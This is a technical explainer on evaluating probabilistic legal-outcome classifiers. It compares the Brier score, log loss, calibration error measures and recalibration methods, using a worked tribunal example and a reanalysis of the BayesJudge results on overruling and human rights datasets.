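Another mistake is to assume that a lower Brier score means a better model when the scores come from different datasets. Hoessly used survey data to simulate osteoporosis (7% of people) and smoking (26%). A model that gave each person's true risk of smoking had a median score of 0.168. A model of osteoporosis that overstated everyone's risk by 10 percentage points scored 0.064.

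The skill score corrects for the difference in base rates. On the osteoporosis data the reference score is about 0.065, so the biased model has almost no skill. But skill scores from different datasets are not fully comparable either, because some cases are harder to predict than others even when the base rates match. In two other simulations, both with half of the outcomes positive, a model with random errors of up to 20 percentage points had a Brier score of 0.179 and a skill score of 0.28 when the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. When they were bunched around 50%, a model that predicted the true probabilities exactly had a Brier score of 0.200 and a skill score of 0.20. A classifier for hard appeals could therefore be better than one for routine claims and still have a lower skill score.

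A score close to r(1 − r) therefore does not prove that a model is useless, since the cases may just be hard to tell apart. Chance also affects scores on small test sets. With 300 cases whose true probabilities lay between 30% and 70%, a perfect model scored worse than always predicting the observed base rate in about 3% of Hoessly's simulations. Comparing two models on the same cases removes some of this noise. Li and colleagues did so by averaging the difference between the two models' squared errors on each question.

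The Brier score combines calibration with how well a model separates likely from unlikely cases, so it cannot show either one alone. The biased osteoporosis model scored 0.064 although it predicted more than twice as many cases as occurred. Model C is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score of the three tribunal models. Some papers still treat a low score as proof of good calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) gives a scale on which 0.20 means "good calibration". At that study's base rate of 40%, 0.20 is a modest improvement on the 0.24 a model would score by always predicting the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, 0.20 would be more than twice the corresponding score of 0.09.

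Van Calster and colleagues leave the Brier score out of their core recommendations for this reason, preferring separate measures of calibration and of how well a model ranks patients. They also find its values hard to interpret, but consider it useful for comparing models on the same data, which is how legal researchers would mostly use it. F1 fares much worse in their review, as the only one of 32 measures that was neither proper nor clearly focused on either statistical accuracy or the consequences of decisions.

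### Comparison with log loss

The main alternative to the Brier score is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It is also strictly proper. The two differ most when a model is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to the wrong outcome | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
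| 100% | 1 | infinite |

As confidence in a wrong prediction rises above 99%, the squared error barely changes, while log loss grows without limit. The two scores can therefore rank models differently. In the tribunal example, log loss is 0.468 for model A, 0.673 for model C and 0.929 for model B. Model A is best on both scores. The overconfident model B is second on the Brier score, but on log loss it is worse than model C, which doesn't use the claims as input.

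The Brier score and log loss also treat small errors differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that the Brier penalty for a given error is the same at every true probability, whereas the log penalty grows steeply near 0 and 1. If a claim has a 1% chance of success and a model predicts 0.1%, the error raises the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected log loss by 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. It would matter to an insurer with a thousand large claims, which would expect ten losses at 1% and one at 0.1%.

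Log loss also favors less confident forecasts. If the true chance is 90%, forecasts of 85% and 95% have the same expected Brier score, but *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that the logarithmic rule gives the less confident of two such forecasts a better expected score. In Hoessly's more extreme example, an event has a 10% chance, one model predicts 0% and another predicts 25%. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.100 against 0.1125), although a client might well prefer the lawyer who said 25% to the one who said that the claim could not succeed. The expected log loss of the 0% forecast is infinite.

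Forensic science has largely taken this view. Some forensic systems report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one account, such as that the suspect left a trace, than under another. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular logarithmic score for such systems, on which 0 is perfect and 1 is uninformative. The score penalises strongly misleading evidence more than weakly misleading evidence, which is sensible when a mistake could help to convict an innocent person.

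The log loss's unlimited penalty is also its main practical problem. A single wrong forecast of 100% makes the log loss of the whole test set infinite, and language models make such forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that the confidence models state in words often clusters near 0.95 or 1.00. The paper moves every probability at least one millionth away from 0 and 1 before calculating the log score. A wrong forecast of 100% then has a log loss of 13.8, but a margin of one hundredth would reduce that to 4.6, so an arbitrary setting can change which model ranks first. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, prefer the Brier score for yes-or-no questions because it handles confident mistakes better.

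Data errors are another reason to prefer the Brier score to log loss for legal datasets, where researchers often extract outcomes from judgments automatically. If a model rightly gives a claim a 99.99% chance of success but the dataset wrongly records it as a failure, that claim adds 9.2 to the log loss sum, about 20 times model A's average per claim. It adds at most 1 to the Brier sum, less than 7 times model A's average.

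The choice of score also depends on how the forecast will be used. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score for tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous. Settlement is arguably one of them. If the parties settle a £100,000 claim at its expected value, an error of 10 percentage points costs one of them £10,000, whether the true chance is 50% or 85%. The Brier score fits this situation because its penalty for an error of a given size is also the same at every probability. Log loss is a better fit when a client will treat a 99% forecast as a certainty, for example by rejecting every offer and going to trial.

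Forecasting platforms also use different scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus a logarithmic one. Researchers who have the probabilities can easily calculate both. If the two scores give different rankings for a pair of models, as they do for B and C, the most likely cause is a few very confident errors, and those cases are worth reading individually.

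## Calibration and how it differs from the Brier score

The Brier score ranks model B between models A and C but doesn't show why. Model B separates strong claims from weak ones as well as model A does. It scores worse than model A only because its probabilities are too extreme, a fault that calibration measures separately.

### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability p, a share p turns out positive, and this holds for every p it uses:

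P(y = 1 | p) = p

Models A and C are calibrated on the tribunal's claims (see the section on F1). Model B is not, because it predicts a 99% chance of success for a group of claims in which 70% succeed and a 1% chance for a group in which 10% succeed.

Model C is calibrated even though no claim in the example has the 40% chance of success that it predicts. Calibration compares a forecast only with the average outcome of the cases that received that forecast, so a model can be calibrated and still be wrong about every individual case. A claimant would learn nothing from model C, but a tribunal could use it to budget for successful claims.

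Calibration is separate from accuracy. Models A and B are both right on 80% of claims, but only A is calibrated. Model B's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer, is 99% on every claim, so it would be calibrated only if it were right on 99% of them. Model C is calibrated but right on 60% of claims. Calibration also differs from resolution, which is how far a model sorts cases into groups whose outcome rates differ from the base rate. A and B have the same resolution, and C has none.

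Models like B are common among neural networks, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still lower its training log loss by becoming more confident. In one of the paper's runs on images, the log loss on test cases got worse late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who picked the most accurate version would therefore pick an overconfident one.

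### The chance of success and the confidence in an answer

Guo and colleagues define calibration in terms of confidence, so that 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The definition above instead uses the probability of the positive class, which here is the claim's chance of success. Papers, including legal ones, often use "calibration" for both.

For a yes-or-no question, the confidence is p if p is at least 0.5 and 1 − p otherwise. Model A gives weak claims a 10% chance of success, so it is 90% confident that they will fail, and 90% of them do. If a model's probabilities for the positive class are calibrated, its confidence is too, but calibrated confidence does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. For example, a model might give strong claims an 80% chance of success and weak claims 20%. Its confidence is 80% on every claim and it is right on 80%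 of them, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it overstates every claimant's chances by 10 percentage points, and it predicts 50 successes where there are 40. The errors in confidence cancel because the model is overconfident about strong claims and underconfident about weak ones. A claimant deciding whether to sue needs the probability of success itself to be calibrated.

A single paper can mix the two versions. Giovannotti and Gammerman use Guo and colleagues' definition, which concerns whether an answer is correct, but calculate their calibration error from the share of positive cases. Guo and colleagues also switch to the positive class when they explain how to recalibrate a binary classifier, and mention the change only in a footnote.

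For predictions with more than two outcomes, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confidence calibration, which checks only the most probable class, from classwise calibration, which checks the probabilities of each class separately. A model that predicts "win", "loss" or "other" could have calibrated confidence in its top answer and still give "other" far too much probability whenever it comes second.

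For general-purpose language models, researchers usually study confidence, an estimate of whether the model's final answer is correct. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares more than ten methods of making this estimate on a set of questions, about 40% of them legal tasks. No method was best both at calibration and at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Such an estimate may help a lawyer decide which answers to check, but it is not a claimant's chance of winning.

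### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals a miscalibration term plus an uncertainty term minus a resolution term. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter derivation, which compares the model with a recalibrated copy of itself and with a forecaster that always predicts the base rate.

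Suppose that a model uses only a few distinct probabilities. It gives the probability pₖ to a share wₖ of the cases, and a share fₖ of those cases is positive. Within that group, a share fₖ has a squared error of (1 − pₖ)² and the rest have pₖ². The algebra that gave the expected score in the previous section, with fₖ in place of q, turns the group's average into fₖ(1 − fₖ) + (pₖ − fₖ)². Averaging over the groups gives:

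BS = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

The second sum is the score the model would get if it replaced each of its probabilities with the observed frequency. The same formula also applies to a forecaster who gives every case the base rate r, whose score is r(1 − r):

r(1 − r) = Σ wₖ(r − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

Both equations contain the sum of wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ). Solving the second equation for it and substituting the result into the first gives Murphy's decomposition:

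BS = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − r)² + r(1 − r)

The three terms are miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. For the tribunal's claims:

- Uncertainty = 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 for every model, because it depends only on the cases.
- Resolution of A and B = 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.40)² + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.40)² = 0.09
- Miscalibration of B = 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.70)² + 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.10)² = 0.0461

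| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.0461 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.196 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |

Model C is calibrated but has the worst score because its resolution is zero, so calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. Model B is easier to fix. Resolution depends on how a model groups the cases, not on the probabilities it assigns to the groups, so replacing B's 99% with 70% and its 1% with 10% would turn it into A. Relabeling can't help C, because it puts all the claims into one group. The Brier skill score equals resolution minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. For B that is (0.09 − 0.0461)/0.24, or 0.183.

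Rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, show the same pattern in real data. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, compared four forecasting methods over 86 days. The European weather centre's system, which they call world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 (the uncertainty) from always forecasting the base rate. Its resolution was the second best of the four, at 0.044, but its miscalibration was 0.066. After recalibration it would have scored 0.200, better than the other three methods' original scores of 0.206 to 0.234. The 0.200 is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers derived the correction from the same 86 days.

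Researchers often report a ranking measure together with a separate calibration error. Flores and colleagues argue in their critique of binary evaluation that these two numbers cannot be meaningfully combined, so a reader can't tell whether a gain in one is worth a loss in the other. The terms of the Brier decomposition can be combined, because they are in the same units and add up to the Brier score.

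### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Murphy's formula works when a model uses a few distinct probabilities. Real classifiers usually give almost every case a different one, so that each group would contain a single case with a frequency of 0 or 1. The customary solution is to group cases with similar probabilities and draw a reliability diagram:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and put each case into the bin that contains its predicted probability.
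2. For each bin, calculate the average predicted probability and the share of cases that are positive.
3. Plot a point for each bin, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis.

The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. A point below it means the model's probabilities in that bin are too high, and a point above it means they are too low. Model A's points are at (0.10, 0.10) and (0.70, 0.70). Model B's are at (0.01, 0.10), above the diagonal, and (0.99, 0.70), below it, a pattern typical of an overconfident model. Model C has a single point at (0.40, 0.40). As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only three cases. Many researchers therefore add a histogram of the bin counts.

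Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ w_b |f_b − p_b|

Here w_b is the share of cases in bin b, f_b is the observed share of positives and p_b is the average prediction. Model B's ECE is 0.5 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.19, so its probabilities are off by 19 percentage points on average. A claimant who trusted Model B's 99% prediction would turn down reasonable settlement offers. Models A and C both have an ECE of 0.

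Some researchers instead measure confidence, plotting the share of correct answers against the average confidence. Model B then has one point, at (0.99, 0.80), and its ECE is again 0.19, but the two versions of ECE match here only by coincidence. The model that gives strong claims 80% and weak claims 20% has an ECE of 0 when it is calculated from confidence and 0.10 when it is calculated from the chance of success, so readers need to know which version was used to interpret an ECE.

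ECE averages absolute calibration gaps, while the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition averages squared ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) is therefore not quite right to describe ECE as one of the decomposition's three terms. For model B, ECE is 0.19 and Murphy's term is 0.0461. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the two measures can rank models differently.

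The same study shows that ECE is a poor guide to overall quality. Yang and colleagues had language models forecast 1,367 events from a prediction market and compared the forecasts with the market's prices. All five models they highlight had a lower ECE than the market, which had 0.069. But the market had the second-best Brier score, 0.187, behind GPT-5 with 0.184, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ECE of the five, 0.041, but a Brier score of 0.194. The likely explanation is that the market prices had better resolution, though they were less well calibrated.

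### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose an underconfident model predicts a 45% chance of success for strong claims and 35% for weak ones. With two bins, all 100 claims fall into the lower one, where the average prediction and the share of successes are both 40%, so the ECE is 0. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.25.

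Even reasonable choices of bin count can give different results. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for one of the Niger rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the diagrams differed drastically. Lu and colleagues measured the confidence ECE of a set of image classifiers with 5 bins and with 2,000. Classifiers with better predictions looked better calibrated with one of these bin counts and worse calibrated with the other.

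More bins reduce the cancelling within each bin but leave fewer cases in each, which pushes ECE upward. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 60 cases probabilities close to 50%, and a researcher divides them into ten bins of six. The share of positives in a bin then behaves like the share of heads in six coin tosses. It is exactly half only 31% of the time and misses by one case, a gap of 0.17, 47% of the time. The average gap is 0.16. Since ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, positive and negative gaps don't offset each other across bins, so the forecaster's expected ECE is also about 0.16, although its true calibration error is zero. With 600 cases in the same ten bins, the expected ECE would be about 0.05, and with 6,000 about 0.016.

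In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) used simulated models with known calibration error to confirm that estimates of it are biased upward, most of all for perfectly calibrated models. They needed more than 10,000 cases to tell a model with a calibration error of 2% from a calibrated one, and with fewer than 500 cases they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. The exact numbers depend on their simulated forecasts, but legal test sets are often small by this standard. Watson and colleagues' annotators, for example, reviewed 1,128 test claims. The same caution applies to published ECE values for classifiers of human rights cases.

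The bias varies between models and can favor the less informative one. Over many fresh samples of 50 strong and 50 weak claims, Model A's average ECE would be about 0.043, because chance moves the success rate in each of its two groups. Model C's would be about 0.031, because all 100 claims are in one group, whose success rate varies less. Both models are perfectly calibrated, yet Model C, which ignores the text, would look slightly better. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that a forecaster who always says 50% can have a lower expected ECE than one who states the true probability of each case. ECE is therefore not proper, unlike the Brier score.

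### Alternatives to the standard ECE

The simplest improvement is to give every bin the same number of cases instead of the same width. Classifiers often give most cases extreme probabilities, so bins of equal width leave the middle of the range nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases had less bias with every binned estimator they tested. They also propose choosing the largest number of bins for which the observed frequencies still rise from each bin to the next. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bins that minimizes the bias.

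Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data determine the bins through isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never goes down. It assumes that cases with higher predicted probabilities are at least as likely to be positive. The algorithm sorts the cases by predicted probability and starts with each case in its own bin. Whenever a bin has a lower share of positives than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two. Six invented claims show the result:

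| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 | Claim 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Claim 2 succeeds and claim 3 fails, so the algorithm merges them into a bin with a success share of 0.50. Claim 4 also fails, and its share of 0 is below 0.50, so it joins the bin and the share drops to 0.33. The reliability diagram then plots the recalibrated probabilities against the original ones, and nobody has to choose the number of bins.

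The miscalibration term is the Brier score of the original predictions minus that of the recalibrated ones, here 0.173 − 0.111 = 0.062. The resolution term, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call discrimination, is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. Miscalibration minus resolution plus the base-rate score always equals the Brier score exactly, and none of the terms is negative. With the traditional method, the terms may not add up exactly for continuous forecasts because, as Siegert explains, replacing the predictions in a bin with their average amounts to scoring a slightly different set of forecasts. For models A, B and C, the new method gives the same terms as Murphy's formula.

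Isotonic regression doesn't remove the small-sample problem. In the example it assigns certainty to three claims on very thin evidence, because it fits the curve to the same outcomes it is judged on. Even a calibrated forecaster would usually look somewhat miscalibrated, so Dimitriadis and colleagues add consistency bands to the diagram. They repeatedly simulate outcomes, assuming the forecasts are calibrated, and shade the area that contains 90% of the resulting curves at each point. A curve that stays inside the band is no evidence of miscalibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the diagrams and bands beyond yes-or-no outcomes, so they could be useful for predicted prison terms.

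In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use no bins and do not judge a curve on the cases it was fitted to. They train a second model on part of the test set to predict the outcome from the classifier's probabilities alone. For each remaining case, they check whether the second model's probability is higher or lower than the original, and measure how far the actual outcome lies from the original in that direction. For model B, the second model would learn that 99% is too high and 1% too low. The strong claims would then contribute 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29 on average and the weak ones 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, which again average to 0.19.

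If the second model gets a direction wrong, the estimate falls, so on average this method understates the true error or matches it. A large value is therefore more convincing than a large ECE, but a small one may mean only that the second model learned little. Berta and colleagues tested their estimator on data with known calibration errors, and it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for binary outcomes. Their estimator can separate overconfidence from underconfidence. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting.

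Lu and colleagues instead change the formula so that vague forecasts gain no advantage. They add up the differences between prediction and outcome within each bin, square each total, and divide the sum of the squares by n². The expected result is a penalty for wrong probabilities plus a noise term that the forecaster can't influence, so no forecast has a lower expected error than the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) develops the same kind of measure for binary outcomes. On the tribunal's claims, models A and C would have the same expected error. This removes C's undeserved lead, but the measure still doesn't reflect A's resolution.

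### Recalibrating a trained model

Researchers can correct a miscalibrated classifier without retraining it by fitting a small adjustment on a validation set, a group of cases used neither for training nor for the final test.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a single number T, chosen to minimize log loss on the validation set. For a yes-or-no label, the new probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

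A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. Model B's raw scores are 4.60 for strong claims and −4.60 for weak ones. If the validation claims follow the same pattern as the test claims, the best T is 3.32, which changes B's probabilities to 80% and 20% and improves its Brier score from 0.196 to 0.160.

Its F1 remains 0.778. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and dividing a score by a positive number does not change its sign. Every claim therefore keeps its label at a threshold of 0.5, and accuracy, precision, recall, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient stay the same. With several classes, the most probable one also stays the same, because T divides all the raw scores equally. A paper that reported only F1 would show no difference between the corrected and uncorrected classifiers.

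This is true only at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.15, model B labels the weak claims failures before scaling. Scaling raises their predicted probability to 20%, so the model then labels all 100 claims successes. Scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so the highest F1 that any threshold can reach stays the same.

As described earlier, the scaled model B has perfectly calibrated confidence, but its chances of success are 10 points too high. Scaling by one number can reduce overconfidence but can't correct a tilt towards one outcome. Platt scaling can, because it fits two numbers and replaces the raw score z with az + b. For model B, a = 0.331 and b = −0.675 give 70% and 10%, which turns it into model A. But the added constant can change labels. A claim with a raw score of 1 would go from 73% to about 41%, so F1 could rise or fall.

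Researchers can also use isotonic regression to correct predictions by fitting the curve on validation cases and applying it to new ones. It can correct distortions of many shapes, but *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that the results are suboptimal if the true frequencies do not rise with the predictions. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic regression never lowers accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 on the data used to fit it, but this guarantee does not extend to new cases. Guo and colleagues found that binning methods, in which they include isotonic regression, tended to change the predicted class and reduce accuracy.

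Guo and colleagues compared the ECE of image and text classifiers after these corrections. Temperature scaling was the best method for images and about as good as the others for text. It cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%, but that of a newsgroup post classifier only from 8.0% to 4.1%. On Reuters news articles, the ECE was already 0.85% and rose slightly to 0.91%. Gains for legal classifiers will probably be closer to those for text than to those for images.

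Venn–Abers prediction gives a range instead of a single corrected probability. Giovannotti and Gammerman explain that the method adds the new case to the validation set, first as a negative and then as a positive, and fits an isotonic regression each time. Suppose a validation set has ten strong claims, seven of which succeeded. For a new strong claim, the method gives 7/11 = 0.64 when the claim is counted as a failure and 8/11 = 0.73 when it is counted as a success. With 50 strong claims, 35 of which succeeded, the range would narrow to between 0.69 and 0.71. A lawyer can judge from the width how much evidence supports the estimate. To get one number, the method divides the upper value by 1 plus the difference between the two, which gives 0.67 for the smaller set.

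Giovannotti and Gammerman tested the method with the language model Llama 2 on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The method consistently had a lower ECE than temperature scaling. It gives two probabilities for each case, one of which is guaranteed to be calibrated, but nobody can tell which until the outcome is known. The guarantee requires that the validation cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

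Guo and colleagues assume that validation and test cases come from the same distribution. That assumption can fail when courts change their case law or researchers change the type of text. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that both accuracy and calibration get worse when the data shift. A temperature fitted on facts taken from final judgments may therefore leave a classifier overconfident about communicated cases, which the European Court of Human Rights has not yet decided.

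## Legal models that F1 and the Brier score rank differently

Temperature scaling can improve a classifier's Brier score without changing its F1, so the two scores can rank models differently. Checking whether they do so for real legal classifiers requires both scores for the same models on the same cases, which few papers on legal prediction provide. The 2024 BayesJudge study by Azam and colleagues reports both, along with precision, recall and accuracy, for four transformers on two legal datasets.

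The four models are from the BERT generation and learn a task from labeled examples. Much of the newer research uses general-purpose language models instead, so the scores are dated. The reasons F1 and the Brier score rank the models differently still apply, because they come from the formulas and from how the models spread their probabilities.

### How BayesJudge works

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of a neural network at each step so that the network cannot depend on a few units. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on. The researcher runs the same text through the network many times, with different units off each time, and averages the probabilities. If three runs give 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the forecast is 0.75, so disagreement between runs lowers the model's confidence. The study's baseline is a version of this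 method that other researchers had developed to detect hate speech.

BayesJudge adds a kernel and a prior. The kernel is a function that transforms the numbers representing the text so that the classifier can learn curved boundaries between the classes. A squared kernel worked best, and the four alternatives gave results about 5% lower. The prior replaces a fixed dropout rate, which sets how often units switch off, with a probability distribution over rates. It contains nothing about law, although Azam and colleagues present priors as a way to bring existing knowledge into the model. Their best setting puts nearly all the probability on rates close to 0 or 1.

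The researchers applied the baseline and BayesJudge to BERT and to three transformers trained on legal text: Legal-BERT, Legal-RoBERTa and Custom Legal-BERT. They trained each on the full data and on 15, 5 and 0 labeled examples.

The first dataset has 2,400 statements, and the classifier must decide whether each one overrules an earlier decision. Lawyers at the research company Casetext picked the overruling statements, and the rest are a random sample from its case law (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021, *When Does Pretraining Help?*). The task is easy because judges tend to use words such as "overrule" and "disapprove". The published figures are consistent with a test set of 480 statements, 242 of them positive (50.4%).

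The second dataset has about 11,500 human rights cases, and the classifier must decide whether the court found any violation. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, balanced the training cases but left about 66% violations among the 2,998 test cases. Azam and colleagues' figures imply a share of 65.8%. Always forecasting the base rate would therefore give a Brier score of 0.25 on the overruling statements and 0.225 on the human rights cases.

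### Two models with almost the same F1

With the full training data, Azam and colleagues name Legal-BERT the top performer on human rights cases. These are the four BayesJudge models:

| Model | F1 | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT | 0.820 | 0.840 | 0.139 |
| Legal-RoBERTa | 0.819 | 0.846 | 0.127 |
| BERT | 0.819 | 0.842 | 0.137 |
| Custom Legal-BERT | 0.807 | 0.833 | 0.145 |

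Legal-BERT leads on F1 by 0.001 but ranks third on both accuracy and the Brier score. Legal-RoBERTa ranks first on both, with a skill score of 0.44 against Legal-BERT's 0.38.

The other columns of the table make it possible to work out which mistakes the two models made. Let a be the share of violations that a model finds and b the share of the other cases that it labels correctly. The accuracy is then 0.658a + 0.342b. The printed recall appears to be the average of a and b, because in several rows it is exactly 0.5 for a model that gives every case the same answer. Solving the two equations gives:

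- Legal-BERT: a = 0.89 and b = 0.74, or about 210 missed violations and 270 false alarms
- Legal-RoBERTa: a = 0.94 and b = 0.67, or about 125 missed violations and 335 false alarms

Legal-RoBERTa makes about 20 fewer mistakes overall than the other model, but more of them are on cases without a violation, the smaller class. Mistakes on that class lower macro-F1 more, so the two models have the same macro-F1.

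The Brier score weights every case equally and also depends on the model's confidence in each answer. If both models had been certain of every answer, their Brier scores would equal their error rates and differ by only 0.006. The actual gap is 0.012, so Legal-RoBERTa must also have been less confident when wrong, more confident when right, or both. The tables don't show whether this comes from better calibration or better resolution.

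Azam and colleagues appear to have used a threshold of 0.5, at which Legal-RoBERTa labels about 73% of the cases as violations, well above the true share. A higher threshold might therefore raise the model's macro-F1 above Legal-BERT's without changing any of its probabilities.

Azam and colleagues give no intervals for their scores, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance. In the 2019 paper, Chalkidis and colleagues trained each model five times, and their best model's macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 0.009, nine times Legal-BERT's lead. The Brier gap seems less likely to be due to chance. When Hoessly simulated a perfect model on 1,000 cases of a condition that affects 26% of people, 95% of its Brier scores lay between 0.156 and 0.181. On 3,000 cases that range would shrink to about 0.007 on either side, and comparing models on the same cases removes part of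 the remaining noise. The baseline versions of the two models also differ by 0.012 in the same direction. Still, it is unknown how much the Brier scores would vary if the researchers retrained the models.

### Always answering yes

The disagreement is much larger when the models have only five overruling examples to learn from. The macro-F1 column below is a recalculation from precision and recall, which Azam and colleagues did not print for this dataset:

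| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Brier score | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-RoBERTa, BayesJudge | 0.504 | 1 | 0.670 | 0.504 | 0.309 | 0.335 |
| BERT, BayesJudge | 0.892 | 0.479 | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.201 | 0.693 |
| BERT, baseline | 0.548 | 0.996 | 0.707 | 0.583 | 0.254 | 0.494 |

Legal-RoBERTa labels every statement as overruling a decision, which gives it an F1 of 0.670 on balanced data. The paper reports its accuracy as 0.496, which must be a misprint, since a precision of 0.504 with full recall implies an accuracy of 0.504. Its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting the base rate, so the model is both uninformative and overconfident. A model that gave every statement a 75% chance of overruling would have about the same Brier score.

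BERT with BayesJudge identifies only 116 of the 242 overruling statements, but it correctly classifies 224 of the 238 others. F1 does not count those 224 correct answers, so BERT has a lower F1 than a model that has learned nothing. BERT does far better than that model on accuracy, macro-F1 and the Brier score.

For the same reason, BayesJudge appears to make BERT worse when judged by F1. It lowers F1 from 0.707 to 0.624, but raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and improves the Brier score by 0.053 compared with the baseline. The baseline labels 440 of the 480 statements positive, which raises its F1.

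F1 can also rise sharply when a model has learned nothing. In a further experiment, the researchers used a paraphrasing program to rewrite the test statements in everyday language. With no training examples, the baseline Custom Legal-BERT answered "no" to most of the rewritten statements and had an F1 of 0.255. The BayesJudge version answered "yes" to nearly all of them and had an F1 of 0.663. Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.527 to 0.506, and the Brier score fell only from 0.258 to 0.249. Nearly all of the gain in F1 comes from the change in the usual answer from "no" to "yes".

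With 15 examples the reversal has a different cause. Legal-BERT has the higher F1 (0.886 against 0.838 for BERT) and the higher accuracy (0.873 against 0.846), but the worse Brier score (0.180 against 0.13). Legal-BERT is wrong on 12.7% of the statements, and these errors can add at most 0.127 to its score. At least 0.053 must therefore come from correct answers given with little confidence. A model that was 61% confident in every answer and right 87.3% of the time would score 0.18. Such a model is underconfident, the opposite of model B in the tribunal example. The Brier score therefore penalizes Legal-BERT for a fault that a developer could probably fix with temperature scaling.

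Neither score is a good guide to how these models would perform in real legal research. Zheng and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of cases overrule another, and that the ones that do usually contain a single overruling sentence. The best BayesJudge model has an F1 of 0.979 on the test set and wrongly flags about 1.7% of ordinary statements as overruling. Even if one sentence in 1,000 overruled a case, a generous assumption, these errors would cut its precision to about 5% and its F1 to about 0.10. The probabilities it gives for overruling would also be far too high, because half of the statements in its training data overrule a decision.

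### A better Brier score with fewer correct answers

On human rights cases with 15 training examples, BayesJudge makes Custom Legal-BERT much less accurate and improves its Brier score. The last row is the forecaster that gives every case a 65.8% chance of a violation:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Legal-BERT, baseline | 0.670 | 0.482 | 0.301 |
| Custom Legal-BERT, BayesJudge | 0.525 | 0.485 | 0.245 |
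| Legal-RoBERTa, BayesJudge | 0.658 | 0.397 | 0.237 |
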